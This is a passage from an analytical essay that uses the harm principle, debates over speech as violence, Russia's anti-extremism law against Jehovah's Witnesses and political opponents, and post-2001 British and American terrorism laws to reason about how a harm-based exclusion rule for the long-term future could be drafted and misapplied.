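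The beggars and loiterers had not changed their behaviour, but their opponents could now point to robbery and murder, while their defenders pointed to the harm of arresting innocent people. The harm principle can rule out a ban on harmless conduct, but it gives no way to weigh one serious harm against another. Harcourt thinks this may be good, because it forces people to look at the harm on both sides.

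Harcourt says that whether the arguments won in court does not matter for his study of how people argue, but it matters a good deal to anyone drafting a rule. He describes four lawsuits over loitering, begging and curfews in which cities presented evidence of harm. The cities won one, over begging in the New York subway. In the other three, judges struck down the restriction on constitutional grounds. So the harm principle may have stopped limiting what cities could restrict, but other legal protections often still limited it. An exclusion rule for the long-term future would need some equivalent protection.

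Harcourt's criticism also applies better to some versions of the principle than to others. Edwards notes in *Harm Principles* that writers have defended many different harm principles and many objections affect only some of them. A rule triggered by any plausible claim of harm is easy to criticise in this way. Feinberg's version also requires a wrong, and any version can require good evidence. When Harcourt reanalysed a well-known set of data on disorder and crime, he found no significant link between prostitution and robbery.

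Some courts still accept arguments like Devlin's. *Harm and Offense Today* (2024) cites a 2017 federal appeals ruling in Chicago's favour that relied on a public interest in "promoting traditional moral norms". It also cites a ruling that "protecting public sensibilities" was an important enough reason to stop women from baring their breasts in public. A panel told to consider only harm could dismiss these arguments immediately, but it would have to hear Kelling's evidence.

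### Is some speech violence?

Kelling's claim was about robbery, which everyone agrees is harmful. Psychological injury raises a harder problem, because offence is a psychological state too. In a 2017 essay in the New York Times, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett tried to separate the two by their effects on the body, and concluded that some speech is a form of violence. Haidt and Lukianoff (2017) replied in *Why It's a Bad Idea to Tell Students Words Are Violence*. (Greg Lukianoff runs an organisation that campaigns for free speech on campus.) They divide Barrett's case into two arguments, the first of which goes as follows:

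1. Words can cause stress.
2. Prolonged stress can cause physical harm, such as the death of neurons.
3. Therefore, certain types of speech can be a form of violence.

Haidt and Lukianoff accept both premises but say the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises show only that words can cause physical harm. Gossiping about a rival or setting students a lot of homework can also cause prolonged stress, but neither is violence.

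They are right about the word "violence", and the choice of word has consequences. In 2017 masked protesters at Berkeley punched and pepper-sprayed people and shut down a talk by the provocateur Milo Yiannopoulos. The main campus newspaper then ran five essays under the title "Violence as self defense". But their objection to the word doesn't help much with a rule that excludes harm, since they concede that words can do harm. Feinberg's definition handles the homework example better, because a teacher who sets a reasonable amount doesn't wrong students, even if they lose some sleep.

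Barrett's second argument is that brief exposure to an offensive idea does no damage and can be educational, whereas long periods of simmering stress, such as those caused by constant bullying, make people ill. She concluded that a university could reasonably refuse to host Yiannopoulos, because he was part of a campaign of abuse. But she thought universities should let the controversial political scientist Charles Murray speak, because he was offering a scholarly hypothesis (The Japan Times, 2017).

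Haidt and Lukianoff accept the distinction but think it counts against Barrett's conclusion. Yiannopoulos's talk would have been over in two hours, and students could have stayed away. It could have done the kind of damage Barrett described only if it added to chronic stress students were already under, and they doubt that Berkeley is such a harsh place.

Barrett made the cumulative argument explicitly in a 2020 debate with Haidt, which Harvard Law School describes in *How tightly should hateful speech be regulated on campus*. She said that hurtful words "pile on" when someone is already chronically stressed, and that a child who has been bullied will react to teasing as if it were bullying. That may well be true, but it makes a poor test for a rule, because the same joke would be harmful or harmless depending on who heard it and what they had recently been through. Haidt agreed that words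 can harm people and that there should be some restrictions on hate speech, but still rejected the word "violence".

Haidt and Lukianoff also object that people react to the world as they interpret it, so students who learn to see words as violence may feel constantly unsafe. They point to a rise in anxiety and depression among young people, but this is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, social media might explain the rise. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, argues more generally that regulating offence can make people more likely to take offence. An exclusion rule that counted outrage as harm would reward groups for cultivating outrage.

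### Dignity instead of distress

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends hate speech laws on grounds that don't depend on how upset anyone is. In *Dignity and Defamation*, his 2009 Harvard lectures, he describes hate speech as an attack on people's standing as equal members of society. In a decent society, people can go about their lives confident that others won't attack or discriminate against them. Waldron considers this assurance a fragile public good that everyone helps to provide. A poster that calls a minority vermin undermines that assurance by suggesting, both to members of the minority and to anyone who would like to mistreat them, that the minority can't count on equal treatment.

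Waldron does not think that offence alone justifies a ban. *The Harm in Hate Speech* gives his example of a newspaper cartoon that depicts a religious leader as a terrorist, which he would leave legal. Some believers might find the cartoon far more painful than the poster, but it attacks their leader, while the poster attacks their own position in society. People will disagree about whether a given cartoon does both, which makes the distinction less clear in practice.

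Waldron's test would protect a sect that quietly practises a hated religion, because the sect does not lower anyone else's standing. The test is less clear about a religion that teaches that unbelievers are wicked or that women should obey men. His argument supports limits on what such a group says publicly about people it lives among. It gives much less support to taking away the group's share of the future, especially if the group lives in another galaxy, where its sermons give nobody else reason to fear losing a job or being attacked in the street.

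### Distress at a distant way of life

Suppose Miriam believes blasphemy is the worst of all crimes, and a million people in a distant galaxy blaspheme every day. She will never meet or hear them, and they harm nobody else, but knowing they are there torments her. A definition of harm that includes her distress could be used against any group whose opponents are sincerely distressed by it.

A severity threshold would exclude mild irritation but might well include Miriam's case, and it would favour the least tolerant people because they suffer most. Adding up everyone's distress would be no better. If ten billion people each lost one unit of well-being from knowing about the blasphemers, they would lose ten billion units in total. If the million blasphemers each lost 1,000 units by giving up their way of life, they would lose only one billion. A large majority could outlaw almost anything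 this way, even if its members barely cared.

The duration test Barrett used works even worse here. It would protect a speaker who leaves after two hours, but Miriam's distress could last as long as there are blasphemers. She is already as far away from them as she could be, so she can't avoid the distress by staying away either.

A clinical threshold would require a recognised disorder. In the 1990s the English Court of Appeal drew a similar line in *R v Chan-Fook*, which held that actual bodily harm can include psychiatric injury but not emotions such as fear or distress. A clinical threshold would exclude most cases of outrage. But in a population of ten billion, if knowing about the blasphemers made one person in ten thousand clinically ill, there would be a million patients. Their illness would be real, but a diagnosis would not settle whether the blasphemers had wronged them. The threshold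 would also exclude people who endured years of deliberate cruelty without developing a disorder.

The best test is whether the distress would remain if the sufferer stopped believing the conduct was wrong. Torture would still hurt, and a woman whose former partner followed her home every night would still be frightened, but Miriam would no longer be distressed. Hart gave a strong reason for not counting distress like hers as harm. If distress at other people's wrongdoing counts, so does distress at anything they do that we dislike, and people are then free to do only what nobody seriously minds.

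The rule would still protect real victims if it ignored this kind of distress. If the people in the distant galaxy were torturers, Miriam might be just as upset, but the rule would already exclude them because of what they did to their victims.

The test can also be applied without deciding whether Miriam is right about blasphemy. *Offensive Conduct*, a dissertation, proposes that a social convention can justify taking offence only if it survives moral evaluation. That might work within a society that agrees on how to evaluate conventions, but a panel dividing the future among rival value systems would have to use one of those systems to judge the others.

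Still, the test leaves out some things most people would want to count. Racist abuse hurts partly because its targets believe they deserve equal respect, so some of the pain might disappear if they stopped believing it. Waldron's account can still count the abuse as harm, because the abuse attacks their standing whether or not it hurts their feelings. *Beyond the Harm Principle* suggests a more drastic alternative: abandon the harm principle and protect each person's sovereignty over their own life. That would rule out torture and slavery, but Miriam would have no complaint, because the blasphemers don't interfere with anything that is hers to control.

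People can still claim indirect harm, as Kelling did. Miriam could argue that the blasphemers' children suffer, and she might sincerely believe it, because people tend to see harm in what they condemn. She might also believe that God will punish the whole universe for tolerating blasphemy. Her fear would then rest on a prediction, like Justinian's about earthquakes, and could survive even if she stopped thinking blasphemy was wrong. The panel would have to reject her claim for lack of evidence, which it is unlikely to do if its members share her religion.

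## How did Russia's law against extremism come to cover peaceful believers and political opponents?

Russian courts applied the country's law against extremism to peaceful believers mainly through its original wording. Parliament has amended the law many times since 2002, sometimes narrowing it, but prosecutors, judges and the experts they relied on did more than parliament to widen its reach. The law works as an exclusion rule. A group that a court finds extremist loses its legal existence and property, and people who carry on its activities can go to prison.

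### A broad law from the start

The stated purpose of Federal Law 114-FZ, *On the Counteraction of Extremist Activity* (2002), is to protect people's rights and freedoms, the constitutional system, and the country's integrity and security. Verkhovsky (2025), in *Examining Counter-Extremism and Religion during the Late Putin Era*, reports that Russians linked the law more often to a growing threat from the far right than to the recent attacks of 11 September 2001. Alexander Verkhovsky directs the SOVA Center, a research group that has collected many of the known figures on the law's use.

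The law defines extremism by a list of acts, with no general principle connecting them. Some are plainly dangerous, such as terrorism and the forcible overthrow of the constitutional order. Others need not hurt anyone, such as propaganda of the "exclusiveness, superiority or deficiency" of people on the basis of their religion, among other grounds. The drafters took this idea from the constitution, apparently to stop calls for discrimination, but the definition could also cover a preacher who says only one faith leads to salvation.

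The list also included stirring up racial, national or religious strife, and stirring up social hatred if it was associated with violence or calls for violence. The Communist Party had insisted on the violence condition, presumably because talk of class struggle might otherwise count as extremism. Verkhovsky points out that the condition only ever applied to social hatred, so it never protected religious groups. Many accounts mistakenly say that parliament dropped it for religious strife in 2007.

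The law did include a harm test in its rules for closing organisations. A court could close an organisation without first warning it if its extremist activity had damaged people's health, property or rights, among other things, or posed a real threat of doing so. But officials could also warn an organisation, then ask a court to close it if they found new signs of extremism within twelve months. This second route required no harm, and Verkhovsky (2008) found in *Anti-Extremist Legislation, its Use and Misuse* that the authorities had used it more than any other.

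### What parliament changed

In 2006 parliament made the definition of extremism much longer. The lower house passed the changes in three readings between 28 June and 8 July, according to SOVA Center's *President Vladimir Putin approved the amendments to the law* (2006). Several of the new clauses mentioned violence but set no minimum level, so on paper they covered a drunk man who threatened a policeman for stopping him. Justifying extremism also became a form of extremism, so in theory the law covered anyone who defended a person who had justified it.

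The clause on criticism of officials covered only knowingly false accusations that an official had committed extremist crimes on duty, and a court had to establish the slander first. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2006), in *President signs law labeling criticism of state officials "extremism"*, described it more broadly, warning that the definition of extremism now included media criticism of officials. A year later, parliament removed the court requirement.

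The other 2007 amendments went in both directions, and Verkhovsky, a persistent critic of the law, thought they improved the definition overall. The main changes to the law and to related legislation since 2002 are:

| Year | Wider | Narrower |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Added threats against officials, justifying extremism, and false accusations against officials | |
| 2007 | Dropped the violence condition for social hatred; added all crimes motivated by political or ideological hatred | Removed justifying extremism, "undermining the security" of Russia, and violence against individual officials |
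| 2015 | | Barred courts from banning the key texts of world religions |
| 2018 | | Made a first offence of inciting hatred an administrative matter in most cases |
| 2022 | Made repeated display of banned symbols a crime | |
| 2025 | Extended the list of banned organisations to informal groups; introduced fines for searching for extremist material; made inciting hatred a crime again, even for a first offence, if it involves justifying violence | |

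Parliament softened the article on inciting hatred in 2018 because Putin proposed it. Investigators had opened 461 cases under that article the year before, according to SOVA figures in The Moscow Times' *State Duma Approves Putin's Proposal to Soften 'Extremism' Law* (2018). The law was apparently easy to narrow when the president wanted to, so its growth doesn't look much like a ratchet.

The most authoritative legal criticism came in 2012 from the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. In *Russia - Federal laws on FSB and extremism*, the Commission accepted that fighting extremism is a legitimate aim but found the definitions so broad and imprecise that they invited arbitrary use. Some of the listed activities involved no violence, and people could not reliably tell how to stay within the law. Russian officials replied that Supreme Court guidelines,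 expert interpretation and good faith would prevent any ill effects, but the Commission did not think these assurances were enough.

### From banned books to banned prayer meetings

Jehovah's Witnesses are pacifists who stay out of politics on principle, and Russia had about 175,000 of them. Attempts to ban them began in the late 1990s, on the grounds that they were alien to Russia and cut off from society, and that they endangered members by rejecting blood transfusions. According to Verkhovsky, these attempts failed, although a Moscow court dissolved the city's community in 2004.

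A deputy Prosecutor General wrote to regional prosecutors in January 2007 about foreign religious groups, including Jehovah's Witnesses, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *Taganrog LRO and Others v. Russia* (2022). He conceded that the groups' activities "do not formally violate the provisions of Russian law", but said they often harmed members' moral, mental and physical health. He told prosecutors to check that the media regulator was looking for extremist material in the groups' publications.

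Later that year an expert in the Rostov region examined several of the Witnesses' books and magazines and found hostility to other churches, but nothing that might encourage readers to try to destroy them. If the law had required incitement to violence, this finding would have helped the defence. But the expert also found that the Witnesses called their religion the only true one, and a prosecutor warned their organisation in Taganrog to stop its "extremist activities".

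In September 2009 a regional court closed a Jehovah's Witnesses organisation. The court heard from two Orthodox priests and five Orthodox believers who said that the Witnesses' criticism of their church had offended them, and it ruled that the literature inflamed religious discord. The judges counted this distress as harm, although it depended on these seven people believing that the criticism was wrong.

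They also found harm where it seemed unlikely. One member had refused a blood transfusion after a serious traffic accident and died. The medical examiner attributed her death to trauma, blood loss and organ failure, but the court blamed her refusal. When parents testified that they took their children to parks and the zoo, the court objected that the families went only with other Witnesses, and so the parents were not ensuring their children's full development.

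Verkhovsky describes how the authorities got from literature to worship:

1. Courts banned Witness publications for claiming religious superiority, a charge that he calls virtually impossible to disprove.
2. Courts banned local organisations for using the banned publications.
3. On 20 April 2017 the Supreme Court banned the national centre because these violations had continued, along with all the local organisations beneath it. Jehovah's Witnesses (2022) put the number of local bodies at 395.
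4. Police and prosecutors then treated prayer meetings as the crime of continuing a banned organisation's activities.

At the last step, a court only has to decide whether the people at a prayer meeting were carrying on the work of the banned organisation, not whether the meeting harmed anyone.

The federal list of banned materials, where this process began, grew quickly after the government first published it in July 2007. By March 2008 it had 101 entries, 62 of them Islamic, and by the end of 2023 it had more than 5,400, including medieval religious texts. The 2015 protection for scripture did not stop a court from banning the Jehovah's Witnesses' Russian Bible in 2017, because Russian courts treat a translation as a different work from the original.

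SOVA counted 4 Jehovah's Witnesses facing new criminal cases in 2017, 36 in 2018 and 213 in 2019. The number fell to about 110 in 2020 and rose to at least 142 in 2021. It dropped to about 80 in 2022, when the war in Ukraine and protests against it occupied the police, and was 107 in 2023. Courts imprisoned 33 of the 105 people they convicted in 2021, 49 of 118 in 2022 and 48 of 153 in 2023, with sentences of up to eight years. The campaigns against Muslim groups were smaller. SOVA recorded between 7 and 22 convictions a year of followers of Tablighi Jamaat, a Muslim missionary movement, from 2017 to 2022, though its information on Muslims is less complete.

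In October 2021 the Supreme Court tried to limit prosecutions of believers by explaining that not all group worship continues a banned organisation's activities. Over the next two months, judges acquitted one of 20 defendants. In 2022 they convicted 118 people and acquitted one. Prosecutors appealed against the acquittals, and courts then convicted all the acquitted believers.

The European Court ruled against Russia on 7 June 2022, holding that the definition of extremism was too broad and that the authorities had not acted in good faith. It ordered Russia to free the imprisoned Witnesses. Hours later, Russian lawmakers voted to end the court's jurisdiction, as The Moscow Times' *Europe's Top Rights Court Rules Against Russia's Jehovah's Witnesses Ban* (2022) reported.

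### Opponents, and organisations that did not exist

In the law's first decade, authorities misused it mostly against religious groups and less against political activists. SOVA Center reported in *Inappropriate Enforcement of Anti-Extremist Legislation in Russia in 2012* (2013) that this was starting to change.

The criminal code already gave prosecutors a way to bring political cases, because it punishes incitement to hatred against a "social group", a term Russian law does not define. That wording might have protected homeless people or gay men from violent bigots, but one court found that an activist had incited hatred against the Russian army, and another convicted a pagan priest of debasing the government of the republic of Marii El. Prosecutors also charged a musician over a rude blog comment about corrupt police officers.

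On 9 June 2021 a Moscow court ruled that the organisations of Alexei Navalny, Putin's best-known opponent, were extremist. They included his Anti-Corruption Foundation and his network of regional offices. A law that Putin had signed a few days earlier barred people involved in such organisations from standing for parliament, even if they had left before the ruling. In 2023 a court sentenced Navalny to 19 years on extremism charges, and he died in a prison camp in February 2024.

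On 30 November 2023 the Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" at a closed hearing. No organisation of that name existed, so nobody could appear in its defence, and there was no membership list to show who did not belong to it. Courts soon began to punish people for displaying rainbows, which they treated as the symbol of a banned organisation. The ruling had a precedent in the courts' earlier ban on "Nurcular", the supposed organisation of followers of the Turkish theologian Said Nursi. Verkhovsky doubts that it ever existed in Russia, but people have gone to prison for meeting to study Nursi's books.

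In July 2025, parliament made it easier to ban organisations as extremist. Once a court convicts someone of creating, leading or joining an "extremist community", officials can now add the community to the list of banned organisations without a separate ruling, according to SOVA Center's *Anti-Extremism Lawmaking in 2025* (2026). The Moscow Times (2025) noted that one member's conviction is enough. Parliament also introduced fines that month for deliberately searching for extremist material. These had no precedent even in Soviet law, though SOVA knew of only one person charged by the end of the year.

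The state still applies the label to very different people. *Russia Brands Exiled YouTuber Yury Dud 'Terrorist and Extremist'* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reported that the state's financial monitoring agency added an exiled journalist to its database in September 2026. Three weeks later the Supreme Court banned the Batal Hajji brotherhood, a Sufi order from the North Caucasus. According to *Russian Supreme Court Bans Ingush Sufi Muslim Order as 'Extremist'* (The Moscow Times, 2026), prosecutors linked its members to numerous attacks on police and soldiers and accused its affiliates of selling weapons to the perpetrators of a concert hall massacre near Moscow. If these allegations are true, banning the order did not stretch the 2002 definition.

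### Weak wording or weak courts?

Perhaps the category of extremism grew because it was vague. Or perhaps a government without independent courts used whatever tool it had, and would have found another if this law had been narrower.

The choice of targets favours the second explanation, because a gradual change in what people mean by "extremism" would not explain why similar groups were treated differently. Almost every religion claims to be the true one, so courts that applied the superiority clause evenly would have had to ban nearly all of them. They mostly banned groups that officials considered foreign or untraditional. Political parties had been treated selectively too. In 2005 a court removed the Rodina party from a Moscow election over a xenophobic advertisement, while a rival party with a very similar campaign stayed on the ballot.

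Abuse of the law rose sharply from 2006, when neo-Nazi gangs were still killing people, so a shortage of serious cases does not explain why officials turned to milder ones. Verkhovsky argues that officials learned by precedent. At first nobody dared to use a new provision, then someone tried it once or twice, and others copied what had worked.

Narrower categories did not reliably restrain the courts either. In 2003 the Supreme Court banned Hizb ut-Tahrir, a radical Islamist movement, for terrorism, although Verkhovsky says it does not practise violence. Parliament has also passed new laws when it wanted them, including laws that penalise "discrediting" the army and increasingly restrict "foreign agents", a label the Ministry of Justice has applied to SOVA among others.

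But the law's wording still made some difference. One court had convicted the pagan priest for writing his pamphlet, but in 2008 another refused to ban it because the definition of extremist material did not include "debasing other people". After parliament made some first offences of inciting hatred criminal again in 2025, SOVA learned of only three prosecutions, probably because the Supreme Court treats this crime as complete when someone publishes a post, so prosecutors can't use posts from before the change.

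The Witnesses' case also fits poorly with the idea that the government simply picks its victims. Members of Putin's Human Rights Council raised the prosecutions with him in December 2018, and officials announced that they would take measures. The number of new cases reached a record the next year. Putin may not have intended to curb the prosecutions, but prosecutors may also have needed no further orders, since the organisation was already banned and the charge was easy to bring.

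The order of events can't show how much the law's wording contributed to its spread, because Russia became more authoritarian over the same years. A better test would hold either the wording or the courts constant. Researchers could hold the courts constant by comparing, within Russia, how often prosecutors bring cases against peaceful people under vague and precise offences, and how often those cases fail. Similar rates would suggest that wording matters little.

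The other test needs a country with a similarly worded law and more independent courts. Moldova is a better candidate than Belarus, which has copied Russia's list of banned materials but has courts that are no more independent. Moldova has had its own Law on Counteracting Extremist Activity since 2003 and broadened the definition in 2025, in response to Russian interference in its elections. Its parliament asked the Venice Commission to review the changes, and the Commission's *Opinion on Law No. 100/2025 Containing a Set of Legislative Amendments* (2026) recommended limiting "extremist activity" to cases linked to incitement to violence or comparable concrete harm. If Moldovan courts have mostly left peaceful believers alone despite the loose wording, that would suggest that Russia's main problem was its courts. Terrorism laws in established democracies allow a similar comparison.

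On present evidence, weak courts explain more of the law's reach than weak wording does, especially for political opponents. The wording mattered more for the Jehovah's Witnesses, because it let prosecutors win without proving that anyone had been hurt or threatened. If the law had required violence, prosecutors would have had to allege it, as they did against Batal Hajji, and outsiders could then have checked the claim. But that requirement would have kept the Witnesses out of prison only if Russian judges had been willing to reject a false allegation.

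## How far did terrorism laws widen in democracies after 2001?

Britain and the United States both widened their terrorism laws after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but many of the most disputed uses of these laws rely on earlier wording. The United States made it a crime in 1996 to support designated foreign terrorist organisations, and Britain adopted its present definition of terrorism in 2000. In some cases, decades passed before anyone used the full breadth of these laws.

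### Britain's definition, part by part

An older British law defined terrorism as "the use of violence for political ends", including violence meant to frighten the public, and did not cover most domestic causes outside Northern Ireland. According to the official notes to the *Terrorism Act 2000*, the government wanted a wider definition because terrorists could have religious or ideological motives and could do enormous damage without violence, for example by cutting off water or power.

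Under section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, conduct generally has to pass three tests:

1. **Action.** Someone does or threatens something that involves serious violence against a person or serious damage to property, endangers another person's life, seriously risks public health or safety, or is designed to seriously disrupt an electronic system.
2. **Target.** The aim is to influence a government or to intimidate the public or a section of it.
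3. **Purpose.** The person wants to advance a political, religious or ideological cause.

The second test does not apply if the person uses firearms or explosives, so that the law covers assassinations. The government can be any in the world, including a dictatorship. "Influence" is much weaker than "intimidate", and a campaigner who wrecks expensive machinery to change government policy can meet all three tests without threatening anybody.

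Parliament has hardly changed this definition since. In 2006 it added attempts to influence international bodies such as the United Nations. In a circular to chief police officers, *Terrorism Act 2006* (2006), the Home Office called this a slight change. In 2008 Parliament added racial causes.

Most of the later widening came from new offences that use the definition of terrorism. The 2006 Act made it a crime to encourage terrorism or to spread publications that encourage it. According to the CPS, the public prosecutor for England and Wales, a 2019 Act extended the offence of inviting support for a banned group. It now covers people who express an opinion supportive of the group and are reckless about whether they encourage others to support it.

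### Why the Supreme Court left the definition alone

Mohammed Gul, a British citizen, uploaded videos that praised attacks on civilians and on Coalition soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan. He argued in his defence that he disagreed with attacks on civilians, but that people resisting an invasion were entitled to use force. The jury asked whether a roadside bomb aimed at Coalition forces would count as terrorism. The judge said it would, and Gul received five years in prison.

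The jury acquitted Gul over a video about Gaza. The prosecution had said it did not seek a conviction if he was only encouraging resistance to attacks on civilians, schools and hospitals there. Section 1 contains no such exception, so this protection depended on the prosecutors' choice.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Gul's appeal in *R v Gul* (2013). The judges observed that the definition of terrorism seemed to cover even a military campaign against a foreign government that Britain supported. The Crown argued that the law had to be broad because terrorism takes many forms and foreign policy changes. It also argued that senior prosecutors, who must consent to each prosecution, would screen out cases that should not be brought. The judges disliked the second argument because Parliament was leaving an official to decide what was criminal, and because the need for consent did nothing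 to limit arrests and searches.

They nevertheless concluded that Parliament had meant what it wrote. They considered the definition "concerningly wide", but found that there were good reasons for its width and that only Parliament could narrow it. They said they would welcome a narrower definition if it still protected the public.

The official reviewers of the legislation disagreed about how much its breadth mattered. Lord Carlile found the definition "practical and effective" in 2007. His successor, David Anderson, called it "remarkably broad – absurdly so in some cases" in 2013, but thought officials mostly used their discretion responsibly. Officials can change how they use that discretion without any change in the law.

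### The ban on Palestine Action

In July 2025 Britain banned Palestine Action, a group founded in 2020 that tries to shut down the British operations of the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. Advisers told the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, that they knew of no earlier ban based on serious damage to property. Officials had judged three of the group's 385 recorded actions, or 0.8%, to be terrorism.

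Those three were serious. Government analysts reported that the intruders at an Elbit site in Bristol carried sledgehammers, axes and whips, and that one police officer suffered a serious back injury. The group had also published a manual on forming secret cells and avoiding arrest. On 20 June 2025 activists damaged two military aircraft at an air force base, and later that day Cooper confirmed her decision to ban the group.

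Anyone who belongs to a banned group or invites support for it can go to prison for up to 14 years. Publicly displaying something that arouses reasonable suspicion of supporting the group carries a sentence of up to six months. Police arrested more than 2,000 people in the first few months, most of whom had held signs saying "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action".

The ban does not outlaw the group's cause. Police guidance told officers that people could still chant "free Gaza", demand that Elbit close, or campaign against the ban. Russian courts made no comparable distinction when they treated Jehovah's Witnesses' prayer meetings as the work of a banned organisation. Still, the British judges accepted that many law-abiding people might keep quiet about Palestine for fear of breaking the law.

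In February 2026 the High Court ruled the ban unlawful in *R(Ammori) v SSHD*, a case brought by the group's co-founder, Huda Ammori. The judges rejected her claim that the group was non-violent, but found that too few of its actions amounted to terrorism to justify such a severe measure. They also held that Cooper had broken her own policy by counting the practical advantages of a ban as a reason for it. The ban stayed in force while the government appealed.

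Five Court of Appeal judges reversed the ruling in June (*Ammori v SSHD*, 2026). They held that Cooper could consider everything the group did, not just its terrorist acts, and gave considerable weight to her judgement of future danger. They upheld the ban even though her decision "may have been borderline". On this reasoning, a few terrorist acts make a group eligible for a ban, and conduct outside the definition of terrorism can then help to justify one. In *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, David Allen Green concluded that the law was already broad and that ministers now had broad powers too.

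Ammori also complained that the government had not banned comparable groups, including animal rights campaigners who had caused about £1 million of damage. The court replied that officials had never assessed those groups as concerned in terrorism, and that the animal rights campaign had ended in 2014. The first reason depends on the officials' own assessments, so it can't rule out that they applied the test more readily to one cause than another.

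The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on 4 and 5 November 2026 and reserved judgment, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). By then police had made more than 3,000 arrests.

### Material support in the United States

The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 lets the US Secretary of State designate a foreign group that engages in terrorist activity and threatens Americans or national security. Anyone who knowingly gives a designated group "material support" commits a crime, even if they want to help only its clinics. The 1996 definition of support included money, weapons, lodging, training and personnel. A 1994 law had exempted humanitarian aid to people not directly involved in violence, but the 1996 Act exempted only medicine and religious materials.

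In October 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act added "expert advice or assistance" to the banned forms of support and raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years. Congress added "service" in 2004 but also narrowed the law. Training now meant teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge, and people who acted entirely independently of a group no longer counted as its personnel. A supporter also had to know that the group was designated as a terrorist organization or engaged in terrorism.

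The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights organisation, wanted to teach members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations. It sued in 1998, before any of these amendments. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Congress could forbid such teaching. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the training could free the PKK's resources for violence, make the group look legitimate, and show it how to use negotiations as cover while preparing new attacks.

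Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the reasoning about legitimacy had no natural limit. Independent praise for the PKK also makes it look more legitimate, yet the majority accepted that Americans remained free to offer it. American law is narrower than British law on this point, since independent praise for a banned group can be a crime in Britain.

### Refugees who helped under threat

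American immigration law has its own rule on material support, which covers far more groups. Since 2001 it has covered support for any two or more people, organised or not, who engage in terrorist activity, even if the government has never designated them. Terrorist activity includes most unlawful uses of weapons to endanger people, unless the motive is simply personal gain, so the rule covers armed rebels against almost any dictatorship.

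In 2006 the Board of Immigration Appeals, the main administrative court for immigration cases, held that a woman from Burma's Chin minority could not receive asylum because she had given money to rebels fighting the military government. In 2018 it applied the same rule to a Salvadoran woman whom guerrillas had kidnapped, forced to cook and clean for them, and made to watch as they killed her husband. The Board had already decided that the law made no exception for people who acted under duress.

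An exclusion rule for the long-term future could have the same flaw. If it excluded everyone who had supported torturers, it might exclude some of the torturers' victims.

The American government later relaxed these rules. From 2007 officials could exempt people who had helped armed groups under duress, and Congress lifted the bar for several named groups, including the Chin rebels. In 2008 Congress also changed the rules that had required Nelson Mandela to get special permission to visit because he belonged to the African National Congress. But the duress exemption is discretionary, so officials can still refuse it to a refugee who was coerced.

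### Orders and designations in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second administration has applied the language of terrorism to several new kinds of target. The measures differ greatly in what they legally do:

| Date | Measure | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | A presidential order on drug cartels, followed by the designation of eight cartels and gangs | Makes it a crime to give them material support and bars foreign members from the country; does not in itself authorise military force |
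| September 2025 | An order naming antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, a "domestic terrorist organization" | Tells agencies to use their existing powers; creates no material-support offence, because no statute provides for designating domestic groups |
| September 2025 | A presidential memorandum on political violence, NSPM-7 | Directs investigators and prosecutors towards suspected networks and their funders; creates no new crime |
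| November 2025 | Designation of four far-left groups in Germany, Italy and Greece | Makes it a crime to give them material support |
| January 2026 | Designation of the Lebanese Muslim Brotherhood, and financial sanctions on the Egyptian and Jordanian branches | Makes it a crime to give the Lebanese branch material support; the sanctions freeze assets and forbid Americans to deal with any of the three |

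The cartel designations extended an old power to groups that mainly want money. The memorandum gives more reason to fear that a rule against harm will be applied to disliked views. It lists anti-capitalism, "anti-Christianity" and hostility to traditional views on family and morality among the common features of recent violence. Americans can still legally hold these views, but agents who follow the memorandum may be more likely to investigate people who do.

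### New words or old ones?

The wording behind these cases often predates the attacks of September 2001:

| Whom the law reached | Wording that reached them | Year enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Palestine Action | Serious damage to property | 2000 |
| People who held signs supporting it | Displaying an article that suggests support | 2000 |
| Mohammed Gul | Spreading terrorist publications | 2006, using the 2000 definition |
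| People who recklessly voice support for a banned group | Expressing a supportive opinion | 2019 |
| The Humanitarian Law Project | "Training" and "expert advice or assistance" | 1996 and 2001 |
| The kidnapped Salvadoran woman | Support for a group that nobody had designated | 2001 |
| Drug cartels | Foreign groups engaged in terrorist activity | 1996 |

These are prominent cases, not a representative sample, but they show how a law can reach new people without being amended or reinterpreted. Ammori never disputed that Palestine Action met the statutory test for a ban. The words "serious damage to property" meant the same in 2025 as in 2000, but 2025 was the first time a minister relied on them to ban a group. A drafter who watched only for changes in a rule's text or meaning would miss this kind of expansion.

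The original wording is broad partly because one definition has to serve too many purposes. Victoria Tecca of the campaign group Liberty points out in *What would a good definition of 'terrorism' look like?* (2026) that Britain's definition governs hundreds of powers and offences. Greene argues in *Defining Terrorism* (2017) that a single definition is bound to be broad because it has to suit all of them. Police investigating a threat to the water supply may need a broad definition, but a minister may not need the same one to ban a group. The drafters of an exclusion rule could similarly use a broad definition of harm to decide which groups to monitor and a much narrower one to decide which to exclude.

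After three years of research, an independent commission led by Declan Morgan, a former Lord Chief Justice of Northern Ireland, proposed narrowing the UK's definition of terrorism. The Bingham Centre's *Report of the Independent Commission on UK Counter-Terrorism Law, Policy and Practice* (2025) recommends counting serious property damage as terrorism only if it creates a significant risk to life or a serious risk to national security or public health and safety, or if it involves firearms, explosives or arson.

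This might not have prevented the ban on Palestine Action. Its attack on a Glasgow factory damaged submarine parts, and staff fled as smoke bombs went off. But the minister would have had to show that the damage was dangerous, not just expensive.

### The case for early and broad offences

Governments argue that terrorists change their methods. This is a good reason to define terrorism partly by its effects, such as danger to life, so that the law covers unforeseen weapons. It is a weaker reason to include property damage that endangers no one.

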